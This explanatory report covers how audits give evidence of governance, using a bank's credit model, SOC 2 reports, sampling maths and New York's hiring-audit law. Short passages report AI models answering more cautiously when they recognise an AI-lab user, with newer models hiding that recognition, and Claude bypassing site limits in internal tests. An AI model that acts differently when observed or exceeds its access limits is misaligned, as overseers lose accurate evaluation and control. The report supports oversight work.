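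Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and the German payments company Wirecard as warnings to auditors. Auditors had approved Wirecard's accounts for years before the company admitted in 2020 that 1.9 billion euros of its cash probably didn't exist. Brundage and colleagues also warn that financial auditors who concentrate on procedure can miss problems that affect a whole company. In computer security, they find that people who try to break in often learn more than people who follow a checklist, because those trying to break in look for unexpected failures and combine several small weaknesses into a serious one.

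Suppose instead that the bank's committee meets within three days of every alert, records its reasons and follows up every action. But it looks only at the stability index, which stays at 0.03 while defaults double. Each month the committee notes that the model is stable, and an inspector who reads the minutes finds nothing missing. A validator who compared the model's predictions with actual defaults would see that the predictions were badly wrong.

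Some critics of paperwork want auditors to talk to staff rather than run more tests. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. At the bank, talking to the analyst who sent the email in May would have been more useful than reading any number of policies.

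### What testers need from governance

The argument for testing does show that good records don't prove good governance. But a test report doesn't prove it either, because a test measures behaviour directly only under the conditions of the test.

Those conditions can matter even when the task is the same. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, varied who the user appeared to be while keeping the tasks unchanged. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the problem harder to spot. An evaluator at an AI lab could therefore measure a model's behaviour accurately and still slightly overestimate how cautiously it answers other users.

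Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that this doesn't let people anticipate new problems. Both are right, because evaluators can give a model tasks that no customer has tried yet, and samples of ordinary use can reveal behaviour that the model doesn't display in a test. A company that wants to use both methods has to make governance decisions about who may read the samples, how often they do so and whom they tell.

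Testers also depend on whoever sets their task. Brundage and colleagues warn that safety teams may be pressured to narrow the scope of their work or approve a system early to meet a launch date. Suppose a manager tells the testers to examine only requests in English, because tests in other languages would take another month. The testers can do excellent work and write an accurate report, but a reader would need to see the manager's instructions or talk to the testers to learn that the scope was narrowed to meet the launch date.

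A committee needs good tests to know what it is deciding about, and if the committee doesn't function, the problems testers find may go unfixed. A clean test result doesn't show that an organisation is governing a risk. But if testers found a serious fault months ago and nobody has dealt with it, the organisation is failing to govern that risk, however good its records are. This is a good reason to test early, especially when a system could cause severe harm as soon as people start to use it.

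The right balance also depends on what the reader plans to do. If the pension fund is buying a single batch of mortgages that the bank has already granted, it mainly needs to know how good the model was when it scored those borrowers. A validation report on the right version, using data from the right bureau, would be very helpful. If the fund has agreed to buy new mortgages every quarter for five years, most of the loans it will own don't exist yet, so what the bank will do when a supplier changes or an index rises matters much more.

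### When a report counts as evidence of governance

A test report can be part of the evidence of governance if a reader can connect it to a decision. For example, Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American government institutes that test frontier models found safety problems in some unreleased models, and that the developers addressed these problems before release. Those findings help show governance as well as model behaviour, because someone used them while there was still time to change the models.

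As another example, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded to its October findings by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. This is good evidence that someone with authority acted on the findings. Anthropic also said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, but only later tests can establish whether that worked.

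A company can also connect a report to its own policy. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, examined the risk that the company's models might act against its intentions and contribute to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report as practice for obligations it might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages severe risks. It also published two reviews of the report, one by its own staff and one by METR. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review among the first audits at their lowest assurance level.

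These documents show how Anthropic argues about a risk and whether an outside critic found the argument convincing. They show much less about how the company decides to release a model, because the report came out in October and covered models already in use that summer.

The bank could make its January report much more useful with little extra work. The validators would list the model version, the supplier of each type of data and the uses they had considered. They would also state what would invalidate their conclusion, such as a new credit bureau or a new loan product. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings in the same way. The purchasing department would also get the list, and would have to tell the validators before signing a contract with another bureau.

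If the bank had done this, the validators would have heard about the new bureau in time to test its data before April. If the purchasing department had forgotten to tell them, the alert in May would have gone to one named person with a deadline of, say, ten working days. That person could have told loan officers to stop relying on the scores until the developers had adjusted the model to the new definition of a missed payment and the validators had tested it again. The fund could then have read the January report together with the alert, the decision and the second set of test results, and checked that each led to the next.

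## What evidence of governance over time looks like

A fund that buys new mortgages every quarter would want to follow such a trail for a year, through every alert, release and exception. The bank should already have most of the evidence, because people who govern a risk leave records as they work, such as lists of the systems they are responsible for, change logs, rejected requests and follow-ups on late repairs. An auditor has to check whether the records are complete, whether staff made them at the time, and whether anybody acted on them.

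### Eight kinds of record

| Record | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| System inventory | Which models the bank uses, for what purpose, and who is responsible for each | Staff may update it only before an audit, or leave out a model that one branch still runs |
| Change log | What changed, when, and at whose request | It omits anything staff didn't think of as a change, such as a new data supplier |
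| Approvals and refusals | Someone with authority considered a request before it went ahead | People may approve requests without reading them |
| Accepted risks, with owners and expiry dates | A named person knew about a weakness and chose to tolerate it until a set date | The owner may have left, or may renew the acceptance every six months out of habit |
| Monitoring alerts and responses | How quickly people reacted when a measure crossed a limit | Someone may have raised the limit to stop the alerts |
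| Incidents | The bank notices failures and looks for their causes | A short list can mean few failures or poor detection |
| Overdue findings | Which known problems nobody fixed on time | Managers can shorten the list by moving the deadlines |
| Board minutes | What the directors heard and decided | "The board noted the report" is true even if no director read it |

The expiry date on an accepted risk matters because it requires a second decision. Without one, the entry would look in order even if nobody had reconsidered the risk. Suppose the validators find that the scoring model underestimates defaults among self-employed applicants. On 1 February the head of lending accepts this risk until 31 July, with a cap on loans to the group in the meantime. If an auditor finds on 1 October that nobody has renewed the acceptance or fixed the model, the bank has been taking the risk for two months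 without anyone's agreement.

To check how many findings are overdue, the auditor should ask for their original deadlines. The bank may report that only three of its 40 open findings are overdue. If another 15 have passed their original deadlines, the true figure is 18.

The records are most useful when an auditor reads them together. If an alert has no matching entry in the committee's minutes, the change log or the accepted risks, it probably never led to a decision. Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors of frontier developers much the same material, including incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs.

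Someone could also invent the records. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (March 2026) reported that an anonymous whistleblower had accused Delve, a startup that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence for security audits. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the alleged fabrications included board meeting minutes, and risk assessments reportedly came already filled in. Delve denies the allegations, which are unproven, and says its materials are standard templates.

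An auditor can compare minutes with evidence that is harder to create afterwards, such as the emails that sent the papers to the directors. Early deadlines for completing records also leave less opportunity to alter them improperly, which is partly why American regulators shortened the time auditors have to complete their own files (Federal Register, 2024). A bank could have its secretary file minutes within a week for the same reason.

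### Type 1 and Type 2 reports

The cloud company that stores the bank's loan records might answer questions about its security with a SOC 2 report. This report comes in two types, both written by an independent accountant about a service provider's controls relevant to security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy.

In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date, according to *Types of Reports* from AUASB, the Australian auditing standards board. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated effectively throughout a period. The accountant has to describe the tests and their results, according to the Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022).

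Suppose the cloud company has a rule to cancel employees' access on their last day. For a Type 1 report dated 31 March, the accountant reads the rule, looks at the software that cancels accounts and concludes that the design is sound. For a Type 2 report on the whole year, the accountant checks 40 of the people who left that year and finds that two kept their access for three weeks in August, while the administrator was on holiday. The bank could not have learned this from the Type 1 report, which was correct but covered only the design on 31 March.

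A Type 2 report commonly covers 12 months but can cover anywhere from six to 18, according to the accounting firm Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports*. A Type 1 report makes sense for a company that has just merged with another and has no settled period to test. Otherwise, the firm suggests that readers ask why the company chose a Type 1 report and whether a Type 2 report will follow.

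Even a Type 2 report doesn't cover the months after its period ends. If the bank reads a report on 2026 in June 2027, the report gives it no evidence about the past five months. Financial auditors have a similar problem when they test a control in September and must report on its condition as of 31 December. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American public companies, requires them to decide what further evidence they need. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, this depends on the risk attached to the control, the strength of the earlier evidence, the length of the gap and any significant changes since the tests.

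The label "Type 2" also doesn't guarantee careful testing. Some software vendors now promise SOC 2 reports within weeks or hours and refer their customers to accounting firms that sign large numbers of them. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, Terry O'Brien of Schellman compared five reports from the same source and found them identical except for the client's logo. The article also warns that a rushed accountant may rely too heavily on what the client says.

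These critics have an interest in the argument because their firms charge for slower work. But two companies with different risks are unlikely to need identical tests. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, told the people who review accounting firms' work to look for identical tests, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (May 2026). Reviewers who suspect a problem may compare the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests in several of a firm's SOC 2 engagements, often about five. A reader with only one report can't make that comparison, but can check whether the tests fit the company's business.

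### How an auditor tests a control

AI auditors have no detailed rulebook for testing whether a control worked over time, so the PCAOB's standards for financial audits are a useful model. Suppose that, after its trouble with the new credit bureau, the bank extends its sign-off rule so that the validators must approve every change that could affect a score, including changes of supplier, software updates and new cut-offs. Over the following year, the log lists 1,200 changes, eleven of them new versions of the model.

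The auditor first defines the population as every change that went live between 1 January and 31 December. If the auditor instead asked the bank for "all approved changes", the list would leave out any change that went live without approval.

Eleven new versions are too few to sample sensibly. If the validators signed off two of them late, a random sample of five would have a 27 percent chance of missing both. *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, from the FRC, the British audit regulator, points out that auditors can also examine every item or pick specific ones. This auditor could therefore examine all eleven versions and any other changes that look especially risky, such as those made the night before a product launch, and take a random sample of the remaining changes.

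The sample should be drawn from the whole year's changes. If the validators were understaffed in August and approved every change, an auditor who samples only January to June won't find out, however large the sample is.

For each change in the sample, the auditor traces it from trigger to decision to outcome. Change 417, for example, is a software update that alters how the application form records overtime pay. The auditor looks up who requested it and why, what the validators tested, when they signed it off and when it went live. The auditor then checks whether the scores of applicants with overtime changed as the validators expected. If the change went live on 1 June but the validators did not sign it off until 3 June, the change deviated from the rule.

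Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, an auditor who can't test a selected item because paperwork is missing should consider why, and should normally count the item as a deviation from the control also. Excluding such items would let a company improve its audit results by not keeping records.

The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: asking people, watching them work, reading the documents and repeating the control. For change 417, the auditor could ask a validator whether the review took place, watch the validator do a similar review, read the file, or rerun the validators' test on the same applications. The auditor could find a mistake in the validators' calculations only by rerunning the test.

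Interviews alone are never enough to show that a control works, but they can explain what the auditor finds in the files. The auditor also has to establish whether the person who performs a control has the authority and competence to do it. One way is a walkthrough, in which the auditor follows a single case from start to finish and questions the staff at each important step. Some questions should go beyond that case. For example, a junior validator might have a perfect file for it but, when asked what happens if a manager is in a hurry, explain that tests are sometimes run after the change is signed off.

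The PCAOB also wants auditors to vary their tests from year to year. If the bank knows that the auditor always checks software updates in November, its staff can take special care with those updates.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose the auditor draws 60 of the remaining 1,189 changes at random and finds no deviations. The best estimate of the deviation rate is then zero, but some of the unsampled changes may still have broken the rule, and the auditor can calculate how many could plausibly have done so.

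If a share *p* of all changes broke the rule, the chance that a randomly chosen change followed it is 1 − *p*. For a population much larger than the sample, the chance that all *n* changes in the sample followed it is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor finds the value of *p* that would make a clean sample only 5 percent likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This value is the 95 percent upper bound on the deviation rate.

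| Changes in the sample, with no deviations | 95% upper bound on the deviation rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The bound of 4.9 percent means that if the true rate were that high or higher, an auditor who drew many samples of 60 would get a clean one at most about one time in 20. It doesn't mean there is a 95 percent chance that the true rate is lower.

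The PCAOB gives an example with the same numbers. If an auditor can tolerate a deviation rate of 5 percent and finds no deviations among 60 items, the risk that the true rate is higher may be acceptably low. With two or more deviations, the auditor may conclude that the risk is too high. A single deviation is harder to judge because it raises the upper bound on the true rate to about 7.7 percent. The auditor might extend the sample, and would want to know whether the deviation occurred because a validator was ill or because someone gave an instruction to skip the tests.

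For the bank's model changes, a bound of 4.9 percent means that nearly 60 of the 1,189 could have gone live without proper approval. This may be tolerable if most of them are small software updates, but much less so if they are new versions of the model, which is another reason to examine all eleven new versions.

The bound hardly changes with the size of the population, but the same percentage means more people in a larger one. If the auditor took 60 of the bank's 40,000 refusal letters and found a review for each, up to about 1,950 applicants could still have received an unreviewed refusal. A random sample of 60 letters would have had a 16 percent chance of missing all 1,200 sent without a review. A computer can match all 40,000 letters with the reviews in minutes, so sampling is a poor choice for this check and better suited to checks that take a person an hour each.

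The auditor also has to judge whether a control is effective separately from whether a claim about it is true. The PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective without operating perfectly. If a bank's officers reviewed 39,999 of 40,000 refusals, the bank has a very good control, but its claim to have reviewed every refusal is false.

### Changes that nobody logged

These calculations cover only logged changes. If the purchasing department switches to another credit bureau and nobody logs it, the auditor could examine all 1,200 entries and find nothing wrong.

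The auditor of the refusals avoided this problem by starting with the letters instead of the log. The PCAOB gives financial auditors similar advice. To look for sales a company never recorded, for example, they can start with its shipping documents.

At the bank, the auditor could find the new credit bureau in the finance department's payment records, because the bureau sends invoices. The servers' own history would show software installations. If the bank stores the version number and cut-off with every score, the auditor can also list each day on which either changed. The auditor then checks whether each of these events is in the log.

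Suppose the servers' history contains 40 changes to the scoring system that aren't in the log. Thirty-five are harmless restarts. The other five include a cut-off that someone lowered by 15 points for a weekend promotion and then put back. Nobody would have found that change by reading the log or inspecting the system the following Monday.

The auditor should also trace changes from the log to the servers, to check that the engineers installed the change that was approved. This is a separate test because a log can have missing entries without having inaccurate ones, or the reverse.

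The second source may also have gaps, especially if the same engineers can edit both. Payments are good evidence here because the finance department has no part in changing the model, and the credit bureau has its own copy of each invoice. For audits of frontier developers, Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing public documents with private ones and protecting employees who report omissions. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, they want auditors to draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the missing evidence would have been unfavourable. The PCAOB is stricter, and requires an auditor whose work is restricted to decline to give an opinion or to withdraw.

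### How long a finding lasts

A finding that loan officers reviewed 38,800 of 40,000 refusals in 2026 will still be true in 2036. But the fund wants to know whether officers are reviewing refusals now, and the finding could be a poor guide to that by February 2027. Disagreements about how long an audit finding lasts are mostly about how long others should rely on it as evidence of current practice.

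Evidence of governance over time traditionally comes from audits on a fixed cycle, such as the yearly surveillance audits under a three-year ISO 27001 certificate. Companies can plan for the visits and the cost, and readers can compare one year with the next. The auditor also returns when nothing seems to have happened, which matters because the most worrying changes may be ones nobody reported. But a finding can go out of date the week after a visit, and staff may tidy up just before the next one.

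Another approach is to review the system when something important happens, such as a new release, a serious incident or a change of supplier, so that the auditor spends time where the risk has changed. Deciding what counts as important is difficult. Financial auditors have established thresholds for what is material to a company's accounts, but Brundage and colleagues note that nobody has agreed how much an AI system must change before it needs a new certificate. The company also usually knows about a change before the auditor does, and may prefer to call it minor.

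Small changes can also add up. If each of ten software updates raises the average estimated default probability by 0.1 percentage points, none will reach a review threshold of 0.2 points, but together they raise the average by a full point. A sensible trigger would therefore compare each new version with the one the auditor examined, rather than with the previous one.

Continuous monitoring could catch this drift as it happens. Software compares the live system with the one the auditor assessed and sends an alert when they differ. The case for it is strongest at frontier developers, which may change a chatbot's filters or tools several times a week. But software can't easily check whether a committee understood what it approved, and somebody has to deal with the alerts. If an auditor monitors 20 conditions and each gives a false alarm on one day in a hundred, the auditor will get about 73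 false alarms a year.

It can also be expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate several million dollars a year for a frontier developer, and fees that large could threaten the auditor's independence. In other fields, a client typically becomes a concern when it provides 10 or 15 percent of an audit firm's annual fees. If a developer paid 3 million dollars a year, the firm would need more than 20 million in total annual fees to stay below 15 percent, or more than 30 million to stay below 10. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a higher limit may be necessary because there are so few frontier developers. A higher limit would make audits more practical but weaken the safeguard.

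An auditor with continuous access also has more to lose by offending the client, who could slow or restrict that access. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC Engagements* warns accountants that their independence may be at risk if an arrangement with a tool provider limits their ability to set the scope and timing of their work or obtain evidence. An auditor who relies on a monitoring dashboard that the client controls faces a similar risk. Brundage and colleagues propose paying auditors from a source other than the client at the higher assurance levels, but the client would still control the dashboard.

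They would combine all three approaches according to how fast each subject of the audit changes. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review releases and incidents when they occur, and use automated monitoring for system behaviour and settings. Each certificate would name the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the system. If a condition no longer held, the certificate would automatically lapse or drop to a lower level until somebody had reviewed the change. Similarly, an aviation organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements must apply to amend its approval.

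For the bank, a finding that loan officers review every refusal might come with these conditions:

| What the finding depends on | How fast it can change | How to check it | The finding lapses if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers have the time and authority to overrule the score | Over months | Interviews and a sample of reviews every year | Managers raise the target above 60 refusals an hour |
| All applications go through the review step | When the bank connects a new website or partner | A review of each new connection | The bank connects one without telling the auditor |
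| No letter leaves without a review | Any day | An automatic daily comparison of letters and reviews | A letter has no matching review and nobody explains it within two working days |

These conditions protect the fund only if someone tells it when one of them fails. The contract could require the bank to report a failure within a few days, and the auditor could publish the current status of the finding, much as a certification body confirms whether a certificate is still valid.

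The daily comparison would cost very little. It would have shown about five unreviewed refusals a day from May, when engineers connected the price comparison website, and the bank could have corrected the software within a week. The bank should run the comparison itself, because an auditor who ran it would be operating a control that the next audit has to test. The auditor could instead put a dummy refusal with no review through the system once or twice a year and time how long anyone takes to ask about it.

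## Does passing an assessment predict fewer failures?

People pay for assessments because they expect organisations that pass to have fewer failures. For an assessment to reduce failures, it has to take place, it has to find the problems that exist, and someone has to fix enough of them.

A New York City law on hiring software gives evidence on the first two steps. It doesn't apply to the bank's scoring model, but it could apply if the bank used similar software to choose candidates for jobs in its New York office.

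### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check each tool for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates of the tool's use. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*.

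The main result of such an audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool recommends 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb used by American regulators, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to look for discrimination.

Local Law 144 has no pass mark. An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.5 has met the law's audit requirement, though it may have broken other laws against discrimination. Readers therefore can't infer how a tool treats women from a claim that it "complies with Local Law 144".

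### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports a study in which 155 Cornell University students, acting as job seekers, searched for these audits and notices in autumn 2023. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list made up largely of companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles.

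Researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit report and 12 had published a notice.

It would be easy to conclude that nearly all the others had broken the law, but the researchers list seven possible reasons for a missing document. The employer might:

- not use such a tool
- not know about the law
- have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool
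- still be looking for an auditor
- have had an audit but kept the results private
- send its notices by email or post
- have put the documents where few people would find them

Some of these are violations and others aren't, and outsiders can't tell whether an employer has broken the law. The researchers call this "null compliance".

Employers also have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law covers them. It applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same software. One gives the score 40 percent of the weight, and an interview and a written test 30 percent each. The other weights all three equally. The first employer needs an audit, but the second probably doesn't.

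Consumer Reports emailed the employers to check the findings. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, so the law had changed its behaviour without making its tools fairer.

Of the 386 published impact ratios, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. This low count is poor evidence about the tools that employers use in general, because an employer with a bad result has a strong reason not to publish it. The city's fines could in theory reach $547,500 a year for a continuing violation, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that in their experience many, if not most, of the tools on the market violated the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined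 to publish it.

### What the published audits measured

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In this larger collection, 53 percent of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This doesn't conflict with the earlier count, because a single audit contains many ratios and counts toward the 53 percent if any of them is below 0.8.

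In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, which could hide more low ratios. Gerchick and colleagues recalculated each ratio under the extreme assumption that all of these applicants belonged to the group in question, and found that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If these applicants came from the same mix of groups as the others, the figure would be 28 percent.

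About a sixth of the reports used test data, which the law allows when there are too few records of real applicants. In some cases, auditors generated the applicants' scores at random. If an auditor gives random scores to 1,000 imaginary men and 1,000 imaginary women, about half of each group will score above the median, and the ratio of those two shares will be close to 1 however the tool scores real applicants.

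The law's measure for tools that score applicants, which compares the share of each group that scores above the median, has a further weakness. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that it can't reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the two shares is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 18 of them are men, women are one-ninth as likely as men to get an interview. Filippi and colleagues worked for Holistic AI, which sells such audits, so they were criticising a measure their own employer had to use.

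Auditors can also miss bias by combining too much data. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used software from the vendor pymetrics. The software recommended applicants based on how they played online games. Overall, it recommended 52.5 percent of applications from Black applicants and 58.3 percent of those from White applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

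The researchers then looked at each position separately. Among the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6 percent had a ratio below 0.8 that was statistically significant. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions. This did not show in the overall ratio because Black applicants did better in other positions.

The data end in December 2022, before enforcement of Local Law 144 began, so they don't show that a particular audit under the law failed. But the city lets auditors pool a vendor's data from several employers, and its example calculation appears to merge all the positions. An auditor who followed that example could report 0.90 without examining the individual jobs.

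An earlier outside study, funded by pymetrics, was also favorable. The researchers inspected seven of the company's models and found that it had constrained them during training to avoid such disparities. That finding may well be correct, since a model can treat groups similarly in its training data but differently among real applicants. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well the applicants would have done the jobs. A low ratio isn't proof of illegal discrimination, as they note, but it is the outcome the company had tried to prevent.

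### What the city's reviewers missed

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the review, which covered July 2023 to June 2025. The city department responsible for the law had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems.

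Nobody has confirmed those 17 possible violations, but the difference shows how much a result can depend on who does the checking. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the problems concerned things such as the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors and the data they used. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their counts match DLA Piper's.

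The department had found the 32 companies through lists of published audits compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, so it reviewed only employers that had published one. It relied mainly on complaints to find problems at other employers, but 75 percent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. A small number of complaints is therefore very weak evidence that employers are obeying the law.

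The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources for more proactive work. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it received so few complaints and did not commit to investigating all the potential violations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies in November to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general.

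This evidence covers whether audits take place and whether they find problems, but not whether hiring in New York has become fairer. *Null Compliance* concludes that its researchers couldn't determine this because employers have discretion over what the law covers. If a vendor such as pymetrics released data from before and after July 2023, researchers could investigate by comparing changes in impact ratios for New York jobs with changes for similar jobs elsewhere.

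### ISO 27001 and the price of shares

Several researchers have studied companies after ISO 27001 certification, but they mostly measured financial outcomes. One method is the event study, in which a researcher estimates how much a company's share price would have moved with the market and subtracts this from the actual movement. If the shares rise by 1.5 percent on a day when the market's movement would explain 1 percent, the abnormal return is 0.5 percentage points.

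Studies of how share prices respond to ISO 27001 certification have produced conflicting results. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* reports positive abnormal returns after 111 certification announcements. *The stock market impact of information security* (2019) reports negative abnormal returns after 76 certifications between 2001 and 2018. The second study also found positive returns after 145 awards under Cyber Essentials, a simpler British scheme.

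Investors may have disliked the cost of ISO 27001 certification or wondered why a company suddenly needed it. Whatever the reason, their reaction reflects the profits they expected. A company's shares could rise because the certificate will help it win contracts, even if its data are no safer.

*Information security and value creation* (Podrecca, Culot and colleagues, 2022) found that certification was associated with higher profitability and labour productivity, and to some extent with higher sales. This can help a bank decide whether a certificate is worth the money, but it is much less useful to a credit bureau that wants to know whether a certified bank is less likely to lose its data, because none of these studies measured breaches.

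### Why certified firms might do better anyway

Even a study that counted breaches could mislead, because well-run firms may find certification easier and be more likely to seek it. Suppose there are 1,000 firms, half of them well run. Each year, 5 percent of the well-run firms and 15 percent of the badly run ones have a breach. Certification has no effect on these rates, but 300 of the well-run firms and 100 of the badly run ones get a certificate.

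| | Firms | Firms with a breach | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, well run | 300 | 15 | 5% |
| Certified, badly run | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| All certified | 400 | 30 | 7.5% |
| Not certified, well run | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Not certified, badly run | 400 | 60 | 15% |
| All not certified | 600 | 70 | 11.7% |

The certified firms are about a third less likely to have a breach, although certification did not reduce their risk. Researchers call this a selection effect.

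A credit bureau choosing between two banks can reasonably prefer the certified one, because certification predicts fewer breaches, whatever the reason. But a government that made certification compulsory because of these figures would not prevent any breaches, and the certificate would no longer help the credit bureau choose, since every bank would have one.

Better detection can distort the figures in the other direction. If certified firms notice more of their breaches, certification may appear to make security worse.

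Some firms also adopt a standard only on paper. They write the policies and keep enough records for the auditor, but staff work as they did before. Suppose 10 percent of uncertified firms have a breach each year. Half the certified firms take the standard seriously and cut their rate to 5 percent, while the other half change nothing. The average for certified firms is then 7.5 percent, which suggests a reduction of 2.5 percentage points, although half the firms achieved 5 points and the rest achieved none.

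*Business Impacts of International Standards for Information Security Management* gives some support to the idea that how a company adopts the standards matters. It reports positive effects at a group of companies and relates them to how each one adopted the standards. But BSI, which publishes and sells standards, started the project with the Rotterdam School of Management, and a few case studies can't show how many certified firms have adopted the standard only on paper.

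### The PIP breast implants

The best-known failure of a European notified body involved breast implants, which a laboratory could have tested. In 2010 the French authorities established that the manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), whose notified body was the German company TÜV Rheinland, had used industrial silicone in its implants. About 300,000 women had received them, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017).

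Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. PIP was insolvent by then, so she claimed damages from TÜV Rheinland. According to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, she argued that TÜV Rheinland could have discovered the fraud by reading PIP's business records, making unannounced visits and testing the implants.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2017 that the medical devices directive gave notified bodies no general duty to do any of these things. TÜV Rheinland's role concerned the manufacturer's quality assurance system. However, if there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, the notified body had to take steps to ensure that the manufacturer complied, according to Irish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*.

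A notified body could thus meet its general obligations without testing the silicone, as long as nothing made it suspicious. This is a serious weakness when a manufacturer is hiding something, because the manufacturer will try to keep the notified body from seeing anything suspicious.

The court didn't decide whether TÜV Rheinland was liable, though news reports sometimes describe the ruling as a finding that it wasn't. Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, explain that the court confirmed that a notified body's role is to protect the people who use the devices. It left national courts to decide whether those people can claim damages from the notified body. National courts had disagreed before the ruling. A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable to French victims in 2013, whether or not PIP had deceived it, while every German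 court that had considered such claims had rejected them.

The PIP case shows why a reader should ask what an assessor was required to examine, though one case can't show how often notified bodies fail. Under the EU AI Act, the notified body for a biometric system can ask for the training data and run its own tests, which is more than the court required of the notified body in PIP's case.

### What it would take to find out

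Nobody can yet know whether the Act's conformity assessments make credit scoring safer, because banks don't have to carry them out until December 2027. After that date, researchers could compare newly assessed models with older models that the law exempts, but the comparison would be unfair if banks hurried to launch weak models in November 2027 to avoid assessment.

Random inspections would be better. Suppose an authority picks 50 self-assessed credit models at random and repeats the banks' tests. If 12 are clearly less accurate than stated in their instructions, the authority can reasonably estimate how far to trust the other declarations. It could also choose at random which banks to inspect in the first year and which in the third, then compare the two groups in the second year to learn whether inspection had improved the models.

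A convincing study of ISO 42001 would need many companies. Suppose 4 percent of uncertified companies have a serious AI incident in a year, and certification halves that to 2 percent. Researchers would need roughly 1,100 companies in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They could recruit willing companies, certify a random half now and the rest two years later, and have an independent team count incidents in both groups the same way, much as in the Gujarat trial.

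For model validation, the bank could do much of the research itself. It could look up every model its validators approved over ten years and check whether the ones that raised the most doubts needed repair sooner. The rejected models never went live, so there is no record of how they would have performed. The bank could have a few of them score new applicants without using the scores, then check whether the validators were right by looking at how the loans it made turned out.

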